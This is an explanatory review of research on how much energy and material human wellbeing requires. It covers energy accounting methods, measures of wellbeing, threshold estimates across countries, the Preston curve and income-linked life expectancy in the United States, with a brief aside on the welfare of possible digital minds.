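# How much energy and material human wellbeing requires

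## How energy use and wellbeing are measured

Human wellbeing depends on energy and materials, but not in proportion to them. Across countries, life expectancy, schooling and reported happiness rise steeply with energy use and income at low levels, and much more slowly at high levels. Ecological economists and development researchers have studied this pattern for decades, mostly to learn how much energy a good life takes and whether rich countries could manage with less. Philosophers have more recently taken an interest in it because, if further resources do little for humans, they might do more for other beings, such as minds run on computer hardware, supposing that such minds can fare well or badly at all. Both debates depend on what counts as energy use and as wellbeing.

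### Energy per person

Researchers usually state energy use in gigajoules (GJ) per person per year. A gigajoule is a billion joules, or 278 kilowatt-hours, and a barrel of oil holds about six. One GJ per year is a steady flow of about 32 watts.

Ecological economists call the energy people use inside their bodies endosomatic and all the other energy they use exosomatic. An adult eats between 1,500 and 2,500 kilocalories a day on average, according to EnvJustice's *Human energy use (endosomatic / exosomatic)* (2012), which suggests 2,400 as an easy figure to remember. That is 10 million joules a day, 3.65 GJ a year, or 116 watts. The bottom of the range is equivalent to 73 watts, so 100 watts is a fair round number for human metabolism.

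*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), by Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, cites the energy scholar Vaclav Smil's estimate that foragers of the late Old Stone Age used about 5 GJ per person a year, nearly three quarters of it as food and the rest as cooking fuel. By 1850 the world average had passed 20 GJ. In 2018 the world average was 79 GJ and the American average was 284 GJ, according to the Stanford University press release *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health*.

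| | GJ per person per year | Watts | Multiple of food energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy of an adult | 3.65 | 116 | 1 |
| Late Palaeolithic forager, food included | 5 | 160 | 1.4 |
| World average, 1850 | over 20 | over 630 | over 5 |
| World average, 2018 | 79 | 2,500 | 22 |
| United States, 2018 | 284 | 9,000 | 78 |

The average person alive today thus commands about twenty times the power of their own body, and the average American nearly eighty times. (Modern energy statistics leave food out, which makes the comparison with foragers slightly unfair to the present, by 3 or 4 GJ.)

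More recent figures are lower. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives 72.9 GJ per person for the world in 2025 and 270 for the United States. The American fall is mostly real, since the same series gives 282 GJ for 2018. The world average rose within the series, from 71.5 GJ in 2018, and is lower than 79 mainly because the Review covers only commercially traded fuels and so leaves out the firewood and dung that households gather for themselves. This omission matters most for the poorest countries. The Review gives 4.5 GJ for Eastern Africa, less than a forager uses, while United Nations tables, which include firewood, give 14 GJ for Tanzania in 2023 even after conversion losses.

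### Primary, final and footprint energy

All the modern averages in the table are primary energy, meaning energy as people extract or capture it: coal at the mine, crude oil at the well. Final energy is what reaches the user, such as electricity at the meter or petrol in the tank. In the United Nations' *2025 Energy Statistics Pocketbook* (2025), the world's primary supply in 2022 was 619 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion GJ) and final consumption was 426. Power stations, refineries and other plants lost 143 exajoules in converting one form of energy to another. The energy industries used 39 themselves, and another 10 were lost on the way to customers. The 426 exajoules include 43 of oil, gas and coal that manufacturers made into products like plastics and road surfacing rather than using as energy.

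This comes to 77 GJ of primary energy and 53 GJ of final energy per person. (The Pocketbook's own figure for final consumption, 51.3 GJ, excludes fuel for international ships and aircraft.) Comparing a primary energy figure with a final energy figure produces serious errors. For example, if a researcher concludes that a decent life takes 30 GJ of final energy, that is 57% of current final energy use, but comparing it with the 79 GJ world average for primary energy would give only 38%.

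The ratio of primary energy supply to final consumption varies between countries. In 2022, Iceland had a primary supply of 969 GJ per person and a final consumption of 350 GJ, a much larger gap than the world average. The gap is so large because much of Iceland's electricity comes from geothermal steam, and statisticians count all the heat in the steam, most of which never becomes electricity. For wind and solar power, they count only the electricity. Nuclear and solar plants generated almost equal shares of the world's electricity in 2025, 8.8% and 8.7%, but nuclear power adds about three times as much to the primary total because statisticians count the reactor's heat. Replacing coal plants with solar panels therefore lowers a country's primary energy use even if its households and factories use as much energy as before.

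Statisticians also change these rules. In 2025, the Energy Institute adopted the present method, replacing a fossil-fuel equivalent method that credits wind and solar with the fuel a thermal power station would have burned to generate the same electricity.

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues prefer final energy for this reason, and because it is closer to what people want. They describe a cascade in which final energy provides services such as heating and mobility, which in turn bring comfort or a place in social life. Final energy is still an imperfect measure of those services. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car, so two drivers can travel the same distance using very different amounts of energy.

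Energy used to make traded goods can be counted in the country that produces them or the country that consumes them. Ordinary national statistics are territorial, so they deduct the fuel a country exports but not the energy its factories use to make exported goods. If a family in Britain buys a washing machine made in China, the energy used to make it appears in the Chinese total. An energy footprint counts that energy in the British total instead, using data on trade between industries and countries. In the Energy Institute's territorial figures for 2025, average energy use per person was 115 GJ in China and 90 GJ in Britain. Some of that gap is due to Chinese production for foreign buyers.

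Millward-Hopkins and colleagues report that when an economy appears to grow without using more energy, it is normally because territorial accounting leaves out the industries that have moved abroad. Countries with good social outcomes also tend to have higher energy use when it is measured by footprint rather than by territory. Footprints are therefore the better measure of what a population's way of life requires, though they rest on more assumptions than fuel statistics do.

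The territorial approach is also hard to apply to trading hubs. The Energy Institute puts Singapore's energy use at 602 GJ per person in 2023, while United Nations supply figures work out to about 220 GJ, mainly because only the Energy Institute includes the fuel that visiting ships take on.

These figures are all averages. A country may use several times as much energy per person as a decent life requires and still have many people who lack one, if the energy goes to the wrong people or purposes.

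### Measures of wellbeing

Four measures recur in the literature. *Life expectancy* at birth is the number of years a newborn would live on average if today's death rates at each age stayed the same. It requires no questionnaire, but it doesn't reflect how happy people are during those years.

The *Human Development Index* (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person, each capped at a maximum, into a single number between 0 and 1. Countries with similar scores can differ widely in life expectancy and income. Visualizing Energy's *Does more energy use increase the level of human development?* compares Japan, at 0.925, with the United States, at 0.921. Life expectancy was 83.7 years in Japan and 77.2 in the United States, but higher American income ($64,765 per person, against $42,274 in Japan) made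 up for the shorter lives in the score. Because the index includes income, which tends to rise with energy use, part of any correlation between energy use and the HDI results from how the index is calculated.

*Life satisfaction* is a person's own rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. *Experienced wellbeing* is how people feel from moment to moment or day to day. Researchers measure it by asking people about yesterday's happiness, stress or pain, or by prompting them at random times to report how they feel. The two can differ; for example, the parent of a newborn may rate life very highly after a miserable night.

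How much weight each measure deserves depends on what wellbeing is. Hedonists, in the tradition of Epicurus and Jeremy Bentham, hold that it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, which experienced wellbeing comes closest to measuring. According to preference theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Life satisfaction is the closest measure of this, since people judge their lives by their own standards, but it matches imperfectly because someone can be satisfied while unaware that their dearest wish has failed. Economists often use income as a stand-in for satisfied preferences, reasoning that a person who can buy more can satisfy more of them.

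Needs theories start from what a person requires to flourish, and capability theories start from what a person is able to do and be. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues list health, safety, nutrition, social and political participation, and autonomy among the requirements. Life expectancy and the HDI suit these theories but cover only part of the list.

The choice of wellbeing measure affects whether wellbeing appears to level off as energy use rises. Needs theorists generally hold that human needs are finite and can be fully satisfied, though the means of satisfying them vary by culture and period. Anyone who measures wellbeing as met needs should therefore expect a plateau, and a plateau is little evidence about wants outside the list of needs. Preference theories give no such reason to expect one. Measures of feeling are harder to interpret because people adapt. Their reported happiness may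 stagnate as they grow richer and get used to wealth, and people used to hardship may give answers that conceal how badly others treat them.

### Three shapes of the curve

Writers on energy and wellbeing often conflate substantively different claims. For example, Millward-Hopkins and colleagues write in a single sentence that recent increases in energy use have, past a certain point, "had no benefit" for wellbeing, and that the returns "become increasingly marginal", although a marginal benefit is more than none. The numbers in the three tables below are invented, with wellbeing in arbitrary units.

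*Diminishing returns without limit.* Each further GJ adds less than the one before but always adds something. The standard example is logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of resources adds the same amount, here one unit:

| Energy (GJ) | Wellbeing | Gain per extra GJ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | – |
| 20 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 7 | 0.025 |
| 160 | 8 | 0.013 |
| 320 | 9 | 0.006 |

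This curve appears to flatten on a graph with an ordinary energy axis, but it is a straight line on an axis where each doubling of energy use takes up the same width. It is therefore hard to tell by eye whether a curve has stopped rising.

*Saturation.* Beyond some level, further resources add nothing measurable. A vitamin works roughly like this once a person has enough of it. Here wellbeing stops rising at 80 GJ:

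| Energy (GJ) | Wellbeing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 |
| 40 | 6 |
| 80 | 7 |
| 160 | 7 |
| 320 | 7 |

*A ceiling effect.* Wellbeing goes on rising, but the scale has a top. In this case it follows the logarithmic pattern while the questionnaire allows no answer above 7:

| Energy (GJ) | Actual wellbeing | Recorded wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 6 | 6 |
| 80 | 7 | 7 |
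| 160 | 8 | 7 |
| 320 | 9 | 7 |

The recorded column is identical to the column for saturation, so a researcher who has only the survey answers cannot tell which of the two is happening. The researcher needs other evidence, such as a measure with no upper limit or a record of what people choose when they can afford more.

*Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), the study by Rob Jackson and colleagues behind the Stanford figures, examined nine national measures. It found that the best performance on eight of them improves steeply with energy use, then levels off somewhere between 10 and 75 GJ of primary energy per person. Some of these measures have limits that could cause a plateau even if more energy still helped people. Access to electricity cannot exceed 100%, infant mortality cannot fall below zero, and happiness is measured on a survey scale with a highest answer. Life expectancy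 has no such built-in limit, so a plateau there is better evidence that more energy has stopped helping, at least with survival.

The shape of the curve relating resources to wellbeing determines how much people who already have plenty would gain from more. Suppose everyone's resources grew a thousandfold from 80 GJ, which is about ten doublings. Under the logarithmic pattern, each person would gain ten units of wellbeing, more than they would gain going from 10 to 320 GJ. Under saturation, they would gain nothing. If the plateau were caused by a ceiling effect, we could not tell from it whether they would gain. The shape also matters when comparing humans with digital minds, if such minds have welfare at all. If human wellbeing saturates, another GJ does more good for any digital mind that can still benefit from it, even an inefficient one, than for a person on the plateau. If human wellbeing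 keeps rising logarithmically, the comparison depends on how much welfare a digital mind gets from a GJ. That could be a great deal for the hypothetical "super-beneficiaries" of Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, which are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The comparison also depends on whether the energy enriches existing minds or creates new ones, each of which would start on the steep part of its own curve.

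## Human development and energy use across countries

To estimate how much energy a population needs, researchers usually start by plotting a national measure of wellbeing against energy use per person, with one point per country. The points rise steeply at low energy use, then spread out into a nearly flat band. The researchers fit a curve, decide what score counts as high wellbeing, and read off the energy use at which the curve reaches that score. This energy use, called the threshold, depends heavily on the researchers' choices.

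### Fitting a curve and reading off a threshold

Steinberger and Roberts (2009), in *Across a Moving Threshold*, a working paper that preceded their published article, fitted this equation to the HDI and primary energy use of 74 countries:

HDI = 1 − eᴬ × Eᴮ

Here E is energy use in GJ per person, and everything after the minus sign is a country's shortfall from a perfect HDI of 1. A higher value of A means a larger shortfall at every level of energy use. B is negative and sets how fast the shortfall shrinks as energy use rises. The fitted values for 2005 are A = 1.24 and B = −0.72, so doubling energy use cuts the shortfall by 39%. A country on the curve with an HDI of 0.80 at 52 GJ would reach 0.88 at 104 GJ and 0.93 at 208 GJ.

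To estimate A and B, they took logarithms, which turns the equation into a straight line:

log(1 − HDI) = A + B × log(E)

They then chose the line with the smallest squared errors, weighting countries by population so that China counted for more than Trinidad and Tobago. The fit was close, with an R² between 0.85 and 0.90 (1 would be perfect). Solving the equation for E gives the energy use that goes with any chosen HDI. Their parameters for 1975 and 2005 imply these thresholds:

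| HDI chosen as the target | GJ per person, 1975 | GJ per person, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 49 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 110 | 52 |
| 0.85 | 210 | 78 |
| 0.90 | 480 | 140 |

The curve keeps rising toward 1 without going flat because Steinberger and Roberts chose an equation with a ceiling there, to match the top of the index. The 52 GJ figure is where the curve crosses 0.80, which the United Nations Development Programme then used as the lower limit of "high" human development, not a point at which energy stops helping. Steinberger and Roberts call the 0.80 threshold somewhat arbitrary. The result is less sensitive to which countries they included, since their parameters for a larger sample of 126 countries in 2005 give 55 GJ.

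Other researchers have looked for a bend in the data instead. Pasternak (2000), in *Global Energy Futures and Human Development*, plotted the HDI against electricity use in 1997 for 60 populous countries with about 90% of the world's people. No country using less than 4,000 kWh per person had an HDI of 0.9 or more, every country above 5,000 kWh did, and the index rose very little beyond the bend at 4,000 kWh. That is only 14.4 GJ of electricity, but countries that use this much also burn a lot of fuel in vehicles, furnaces and power stations. Pasternak estimated that they use about 7.5 units of primary energy for each unit of electricity, which puts the bend at around 108 GJ of primary energy per person.

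Pasternak saw this bend in the data points, but the curve fitted to them doesn't have one. The curve is logarithmic and adds 0.063 to the HDI with every doubling of electricity use. It predicts an HDI of only 0.83 at 4,000 kWh and doesn't reach 0.9 until about 8,900 kWh. The real scores therefore rise faster before the bend and flatten more sharply after it than logarithmic returns would imply. Steinberger and Roberts also tried a logarithm but rejected it because its errors followed a pattern and it can predict scores above 1, the HDI's maximum. That cap may cause some of the extra flattening. The index's treatment of income doesn't explain all of it, since Pasternak found the same bend using only life expectancy and education.

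Pasternak used the 4,000 kWh figure as a target for poor countries rather than a limit for rich ones. Bringing everyone in the sample up to it in 1997 would have taken about 2.3 times the electricity those countries used. Pasternak also warned against concluding that countries above the bend were wasteful, since their incomes kept rising with electricity use. *SDG Charter 2025* (2025), from the Indian research institute TERI, still cites the figure in arguing that billions of people lack the energy they need.

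Martínez and Ebenhack (2008) plotted HDI against energy use for 120 nations in *Understanding the role of energy consumption in human development* and found two trends. In most countries, HDI rose steeply with energy use among the energy-poor, moderately among countries in transition, and essentially not at all among the heaviest users. Big energy exporters, including members of OPEC and some former Soviet states, followed a separate trend. According to Visualizing Energy, Turkmenistan, a gas exporter, and Australia both use about 239 GJ per person, but Turkmenistan's HDI is 0.71 and Australia's is 0.94. Exporters probably get less human development per GJ because they use a lot of energy to produce fuel for foreigners and often sell fuel cheaply at home.

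### Thresholds over time

In 1985, the physicist José Goldemberg and colleagues estimated that one kilowatt per person, or 32 GJ a year, could cover "basic needs and much more". Steinberger and Roberts questioned why such a figure should stay constant over time. In their working paper, the energy use associated with an HDI of 0.8 fell from 110 GJ in 1975 to 50 GJ in 2005. According to Steinberger, in *Energising Human Development*, the published article, Steinberger and Roberts (2010), *From constraint to sufficiency*, reports a smaller fall, from 100 to 60 GJ.

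The world's average energy use was 60% of the working paper's threshold in 1975, passed it around 1990, and reached 150% of it in 2005. Since about 1990, the energy the world used would have been enough for everyone to have high human development if countries had shared it equally and each had turned it into human development as well as the average country does.

Better technology is an obvious reason the threshold fell, since a modern fridge or power station does the same job with less energy. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, credits improved efficiency with lowering the energy needed for a given HDI between 2012 and 2017. But anything that raises the HDI without using more energy, such as cheaper vaccines or more schooling, also lifts the curve, so that it reaches 0.8 at a lower level of energy use. Some of the gains in life expectancy since 1975 probably had little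 to do with energy.

The trend over time also depends on whether a researcher tracks the energy needed for a fixed score or the energy use at which the curve bends. Pasternak found that the plateau rose from an HDI of about 0.875 in 1980 to 0.925 in 1997, while the bend stayed at roughly 4,000 kWh. This is compatible with what Steinberger and Roberts found, because if the curve moves straight up, the energy needed for any fixed score falls while the bend stays at the same energy use.

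A more recent analysis found a shift in the opposite direction. *Behind the Paper*, a post on Springer Nature's website for researchers, describes fitting an S-shaped curve to the HDI and countries' material footprints, which count materials rather than energy. The point where returns begin to diminish moved towards higher resource use over the years, and the post suggests that rising expectations or slow social responses may be the cause. However, the same point dropped sharply around the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. This was probably because people bought less while their schooling and life expectancy, which change slowly, stayed about the same, not because they needed much less. If so, the point partly reflects how much countries are consuming at the time, and energy thresholds may have the same problem.

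### Average countries and the best performers

All the curves so far run through the middle of the dots and show what a typical country achieves with a given amount of energy. In *Human well-being and per capita energy use*, Rob Jackson and colleagues instead fitted their curve to the best performance at each level of energy use, which makes sense if the question is what energy makes possible. A country that uses 60 GJ per person but is in a civil war scores badly for reasons unrelated to energy. Its low score pulls down a curve fitted through the middle of the dots, but not one fitted along the top.

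The study used data on 140 countries from 1971 to 2018. The review *Energy Consumption and Human Well-Being* lists its nine measures as access to electricity, air quality, food supply, income inequality, happiness, infant mortality, life expectancy, prosperity and sanitation. Eight of them levelled off by 75 GJ per person a year, including five that did so by 30 GJ. Air quality kept improving up to 125 GJ, roughly Denmark's energy use, perhaps because countries tend to industrialise on dirty fuels and clean up once they are rich.

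Jackson and colleagues combined the measures in two ways, which Garthwaite (2022) describes in *Study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health and well-being*, alongside a figure from the paper. Averaging each country's scores and then fitting the top curve put 95% of maximum performance at 74 GJ. Fitting a top curve to each measure and then combining the nine curves put it at 58 GJ. The second estimate is lower, probably because a different country can lead on each measure, whereas the first requires a single country to do well on all of them. The 79 GJ that the paper calls a sufficiency threshold is the 2018 world average, which happens to be just above both estimates.

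A few unusual countries or bad statistics can determine the shape of a curve drawn through the best results at each level of energy use. The curve may also flatten too early, because far fewer countries use 250 GJ per person than 50 GJ, and the best result in a small group tends to be lower than the best result in a large one.

A country can make the paper's list of the ten best performers by scoring close to the maximum for its level of energy use, whether high or low. The list therefore includes Iceland, one of the heaviest energy users in the world, as well as Bangladesh and Sri Lanka.

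### Why estimates disagree

Burke (2020), in *Energy-Sufficiency for a Just Transition*, reviewed 18 studies published between 2010 and 2019 and took one threshold from each, converted to primary energy. The thresholds ranged from 60 to 221 GJ per person, with a mean of 132, and 11 of the 18 were between 100 and 150.

The choice of cut-off alone could produce most of this spread. Studies that used the HDI counted scores as high from cut-offs ranging from 0.75 to 0.90 and above. On Steinberger and Roberts's curve for 2005, an HDI of 0.75 takes 38 GJ and an HDI of 0.90 takes 137 GJ, 3.6 times as much. The review's highest threshold is 3.7 times its lowest.

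The studies also estimated different thresholds. Some estimated the least energy with which a country can reach high development, which is where the plateau begins. Others estimated the higher level past which more energy adds little or nothing. Burke wanted the maximum energy use associated with improvements in wellbeing, and so took the highest figure whenever a study gave results for several outcomes. This raises the mean and helps to explain why 132 GJ is so far above the range that Jackson and colleagues found. Another reason is that Jackson and colleagues used the best-performing countries rather than typical ones.

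The energy threshold also depends on how a study measures wellbeing. Half of the 18 studies used the HDI, and the rest used measures such as life satisfaction or purpose-built indices of quality of life. The highest threshold, 221 GJ, came from a quality-of-life measure. The HDI also varies between studies. Steinberger's curve for 2012 and the working paper's figure for 2005 both put "high" human development at 50 GJ, but "high" meant an HDI above 0.7 for 2012 and above 0.8 for 2005, and the United Nations changed the formula between the two estimates.

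Burke left out studies that reported only energy footprints, and including them can change the conclusion. *The energy requirements of a developed world* (Arto Olaizola, Capellán Pérez and colleagues, 2016) compared territorial energy use with footprints in 40 countries from 1995 to 2008 and found that territorial figures understate the energy required for high development. The smallest footprint among highly developed countries was 33% above the world's average energy use, or about 100 GJ if that average is 75 GJ. Steinberger and Roberts, by contrast, concluded that the world already used 50% more energy than it needed. The two results differ on whether the world's energy use would be enough if it were shared equally. Accounting methods may not explain the whole difference, because the studies also covered different sets of countries.

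Burke considers the studies' agreement that there is a plateau more important than their disagreement about where it is. I would give that agreement less weight if all the studies had used curves with a ceiling, as Steinberger and Roberts did.

 Pasternak's bend is better evidence, because it shows up in the dots before anyone fits a curve to them.

### From country averages to human needs

Suppose everyone needs 40 GJ of energy a year and gains nothing from more. A country that shares its energy equally can meet everyone's needs with an average of 40 GJ per person. In another country, where half the people use 20 GJ and the other half use 140 GJ, the average is 80 GJ, but half the people still have less than they need. Because real countries are unequal, a threshold taken from national averages can be well above what a person needs.

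*Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living* broadens this criticism, arguing that national data reveal little about how much energy a differently organised society would need, because they come from a world with uneven trade, large economic inequalities and a wasteful consumer culture. Researchers who instead add up the energy needed to provide the goods and services a decent life requires get much lower figures, around 10 to 30 GJ of final energy per person, according to *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland*.

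Household data also suggest that energy use may matter within rich countries even if wellbeing does not rise with energy use between them. *Household energy-saving behavior, its consumption, and life satisfaction in 37 countries* found that higher energy consumption was associated with higher life satisfaction in high-income countries too, although the coefficient was less than a third as large as elsewhere (0.010 against 0.035). This is a correlation, but it looks more like diminishing returns than saturation.

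The curve compares different countries, so it doesn't necessarily show how one country's HDI would change if it used more energy. Steinberger calculated that if 135 countries each used 85 GJ per person, their average HDI would rise from 0.68 to 0.78. This assumes that energy use is what limits HDI in poor countries. Energy does power clinics and schools, but countries with higher incomes and better governments also build more of them, and buy more cars and air conditioners, which raises their energy use. Turkmenistan's energy use hasn't given it Australia's HDI, so extra energy alone might not raise Nigeria's HDI as much as the curve implies.

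The same problem arises when people infer that rich countries could cut their energy use without loss. Denmark uses less than half as much energy per person as the United States and has a slightly higher HDI. But Americans who had to live on Danish amounts of energy next year would still have American suburbs, houses and commutes. The comparison shows that a rich society can run on 122 GJ per person, but not what another society would have to spend or give up to get there, or how long it would take.

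Changes within countries are more informative. Steinberger and Roberts show that Costa Rica, India and the United States all raised their HDI between 1975 and 2005 while their energy use per person stayed fairly stable. In *Decoupling Between Human Development and Energy Consumption within Footprint Accounts*, Akizu-Gardoki, Bueno and colleagues looked for cases that don't depend on moving factories abroad. They identified six countries in which human development and energy footprints continuously decoupled, and found decoupling in poor countries as well as rich ones. This is good evidence that development doesn't always need proportionally more energy, but weaker evidence about the effects of deep cuts. Countries that have cut their energy use far and fast, such as Russia in the 1990s, have mostly done so during an economic collapse, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of using less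 energy.

Countries also depend on one another, and footprints account for the part of that dependence that comes from trade in goods. Steinberger reports that when she and her colleagues ran a similar analysis with carbon emissions adjusted for trade, countries moved closer to the curve, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Trade therefore explains some, but not all, of the apparent success of countries that do well on little energy.

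Research is harder to account for. A country that uses 30 GJ per person can vaccinate its children with vaccines that scientists in a 200 GJ country developed. Its footprint includes the energy used to make the doses but little of the energy used in the decades of laboratory work behind them. Its low infant mortality shows what a country can achieve on 30 GJ per person when much richer countries also exist. Comparing today's countries cannot show whether a world in which everyone used 30 GJ would have invented the vaccines. But even the countries that do the most research spend only a few percent of national income on it, so a world that used much less energy could perhaps still support it.

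## Income, energy and life expectancy

Vaccines can lengthen lives in a poor country without raising incomes or energy use there. In 1975, the demographer Samuel Preston tried to estimate how much of the twentieth century's gain in life expectancy came from such advances and how much from countries' own economic growth. Later researchers have asked the same question about energy use.

### The Preston curve

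In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development*, Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against national income per person for the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. In each period, the countries lay along a curve that rose steeply at low incomes and flattened at high ones. Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006) redrew this "Preston curve" with later data and found that average health outside the rich countries was still closely related to income.

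On a graph of life expectancy against income, a country can rise in two ways. If it gets richer, it moves along the curve because its families eat better and its cities can afford sewers. If a cheap measles vaccine arrives, people live longer at the same income and the curve shifts upwards.

To separate the two, Preston estimated how long people in the 1960s would have lived if their countries had reached their 1960s incomes but stayed on the 1930s curve. Income growth accounted for only 10 to 25% of the world's gain in life expectancy between the two decades. The rest came from the curve's upward shift, which Preston attributed mainly to medicine and public health.

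The shift is a residual, so it includes anything that lengthened lives other than a country's own current income. Preston's estimate therefore describes what a single country gains in life expectancy from growth while the rest of the world supplies the knowledge.

On the flat part of the curve, income may make no visible difference at all. Ponthieres and Thibault (2026), in *Life Expectancy, Income and Long-Term Care*, report that the Preston curve disappears among countries that spend heavily on long-term care for the old. They suggest that people who expect large care costs in old age change how much they invest in staying healthy. A simpler explanation may do some of the work, because countries that can afford a lot of long-term care are mostly rich already. (How flat the top looks also depends on the scale, and some researchers transform life expectancy in a way that removes the flattening.)

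### How much of the gain energy accounts for

Steinberger, Lamb and Sakai (2020), in *Your money or your life?*, applied a version of Preston's method to energy. Their data cover 70 countries with 80% of the world's people, and average life expectancy in these countries rose by almost 14 years between 1971 and 2014. They began by fitting a line for each of the two years:

life expectancy = a + b × x

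Here x is the logarithm of primary energy use per person, b is how many years of life go with each step up in x, and a sets the height of the line. Subtracting the 1971 line from the 2014 line and averaging over all the countries splits the gain into two parts:

average gain = [change in a + (change in b) × (average x)] + (average b) × (change in x)

The part in square brackets is the shift of the line, the extra years a country would have gained with no change in its energy use. The last part is movement along the line, the years attributed to the average growth in energy use. That number is the average gap in life expectancy between two countries whose energy use differs by the same amount. Each country also moves closer to the line or further from it, but these movements average to zero.

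Primary energy growth accounts for 26% of the gain, or about three and a half years. Yet energy use and life expectancy go together fairly closely in any one year. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose each doubling of energy use goes with six more years of life, the whole line shifts up by nine years, and every country increases its energy use by 41%, which is half a doubling:

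| Country | GJ, 1971 | Life expectancy, 1971 | GJ, 2014 | Life expectancy, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 14 | 52 |
| B | 40 | 52 | 57 | 64 |
| C | 160 | 64 | 226 | 76 |

In either year, a country's energy use perfectly predicts its life expectancy. But each country's life expectancy rose by twelve years, and only three of those years came from using more energy. To gain all twelve by moving along the 1971 line, country A would have had to quadruple its energy use to match country B's. Energy use differs enormously between countries, which makes the correlation strong, but each country's use grew by only a small part of that difference, so energy growth contributed little to the gain in life expectancy.

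Steinberger and colleagues repeated the calculation for other possible drivers:

| Driver | Share of the gain in life expectancy | Average fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | 22% | 0.58 |
| Primary energy | 26% | 0.52 |
| Income at market exchange rates | 29% | 0.65 |
| Food supply | 45% | 0.50 |
| Income adjusted for local prices | 53% | 0.67 |
| Household electricity | 60% | 0.68 |

Food supply accounts for about six years of life expectancy, far more than primary energy does, although it fits the life expectancy data slightly less well. Countries differ much less in calories than in energy, so a modest increase in calories closes much of the gap between a poor country's diet and a rich country's.

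The shares add up to well over 100% because the drivers overlap. Families with more income buy more food and electricity, so the same extra years of life are counted in several rows. The share for locally adjusted income is at least twice Preston's 10 to 25%. Perhaps major medical advances, such as antibiotics, made the 1930s to 1960s unusual. But the two studies also cover different countries and fit different curves.

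Steinberger and colleagues accept that a strong result from this method can't establish a cause. A weak result can't rule one out either, although they argue that it can. Power stations and appliances became more efficient between 1971 and 2014, so people got more light and refrigeration from each GJ of primary energy. The method counts that benefit as a shift of the line rather than as a contribution from energy. Household electricity is closer to what people use than primary energy is, and it has the highest share in the table.

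The 60% for electricity needs caution too. The method gives a high score to anything that rich countries have much more of and that spread quickly after 1971, whether or not it lengthens life. Television sets would probably score high, though they are a much less plausible cause of long life than refrigerators, which keep food safe.

The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single figure. Over these four decades, growth in primary energy accounts for 90% of the growth in income at market exchange rates, but only about a quarter of the growth in life expectancy. Steinberger and colleagues conclude that cuts in primary energy need not be catastrophic for wellbeing as long as food and household electricity are given priority.

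### The American reversal

In the decades that Preston studied, incomes rose and so did life expectancy at a given income. That pattern ended in the United States after 2010. *The U.S. Mortality Crisis as a Preston Curve Reversal* (Khanna, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) plots Preston curves across American states for years from 1980 to 2019, and across counties from 2000 to 2019. Until 2010 the curves moved right as incomes rose and up as people lived longer. From 2010 to 2019 they kept moving right but stopped moving up. A state in 2019 therefore tended to have a lower life expectancy than a state with the same real income had in 2010.

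The curve also became steeper. Richer states and counties kept or extended their gains in life expectancy, while poorer ones stagnated or declined. Haas and Sunde (2025), in *Decomposing longevity*, also find that life expectancy has diverged across American states.

Khanna and colleagues tested whether the result was an artefact. The recession that began in 2007 had depressed incomes in 2010, so they used 2006 incomes instead, and the pattern remained. It also remained when they adjusted for regional prices and when they replaced income with the share of people who had been to college. It holds for men and women and for Black and White Americans. The reversal is among people under about 64, however, while those over 75 went on living longer in the usual way. At some ages and incomes, death rates were higher in 2019 than in 2000.

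If the 2010 relationships between life expectancy and social and economic conditions had still held in 2019, the growth in income, wealth, college education and health insurance would have produced longer lives than Americans actually had, while changes in poverty, inequality, marriage and social capital would have produced shorter ones. Khanna and colleagues see this as a hint that social breakdown held life expectancy back, but they don't claim to have found the cause. They also raise the possibility that the 2010s were a return to a slower trend, after better treatment of heart disease gave life expectancy an unusual lift around 2000.

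The stall in the national figure has since ended. Life expectancy reached a record 79 years in 2024, according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). Tsai (2026) reports in *Provisional Data* that the death rate fell by another 4.6% in 2025, to the lowest ever recorded. After ten years of economic growth, the record life expectancy is only slightly higher than it was a decade earlier. National figures also can't show whether the gap between rich and poor places has narrowed.

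Rising national income did not bring longer lives in the United States in the 2010s, but the gap in life expectancy between the country's richer and poorer places grew. The flat relationship between income and life expectancy across rich countries is therefore poor evidence that everyone in them has enough.

### Income and survival within countries

The link between income and life expectancy is clearer in data on individuals. In *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014*, Chetty, Stepner and colleagues (2016) linked tax records to death records for Americans aged 40 to 76, covering 1.4 billion person-years. At the death rates of the time, a 40-year-old man in the poorest 1% could expect to live to 72.7 and one in the richest 1% to 87.3, a gap of 14.6 years. For women the gap was 10.1 years. Life expectancy rose with income across the whole income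 range.

The gains did shrink in dollar terms. Chetty and colleagues give three increases in household income that each went with about the same extra life, 0.7 to 0.9 years:

| Increase in income | Extra dollars | Doublings of income |
|---|---|---|
| $14,000 to $20,000 | 6,000 | 0.5 |
| $161,000 to $224,000 | 63,000 | 0.5 |
| $224,000 to $1.95 million | 1.7 million | 3.1 |

The first two rows are consistent with logarithmic returns, since half a doubling of income brings the same gain at $14,000 as at $161,000. Above $224,000, the returns are much smaller than logarithmic. Three increases are too few to establish the whole curve's shape, but they suggest diminishing returns over most of the range and something closer to saturation among the very rich.

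The gap between rich and poor also grew. Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy among the richest 5% rose by 2.3 years for men and 2.9 years for women. Among the poorest 5%, it rose by 0.3 years for men and hardly at all for women.

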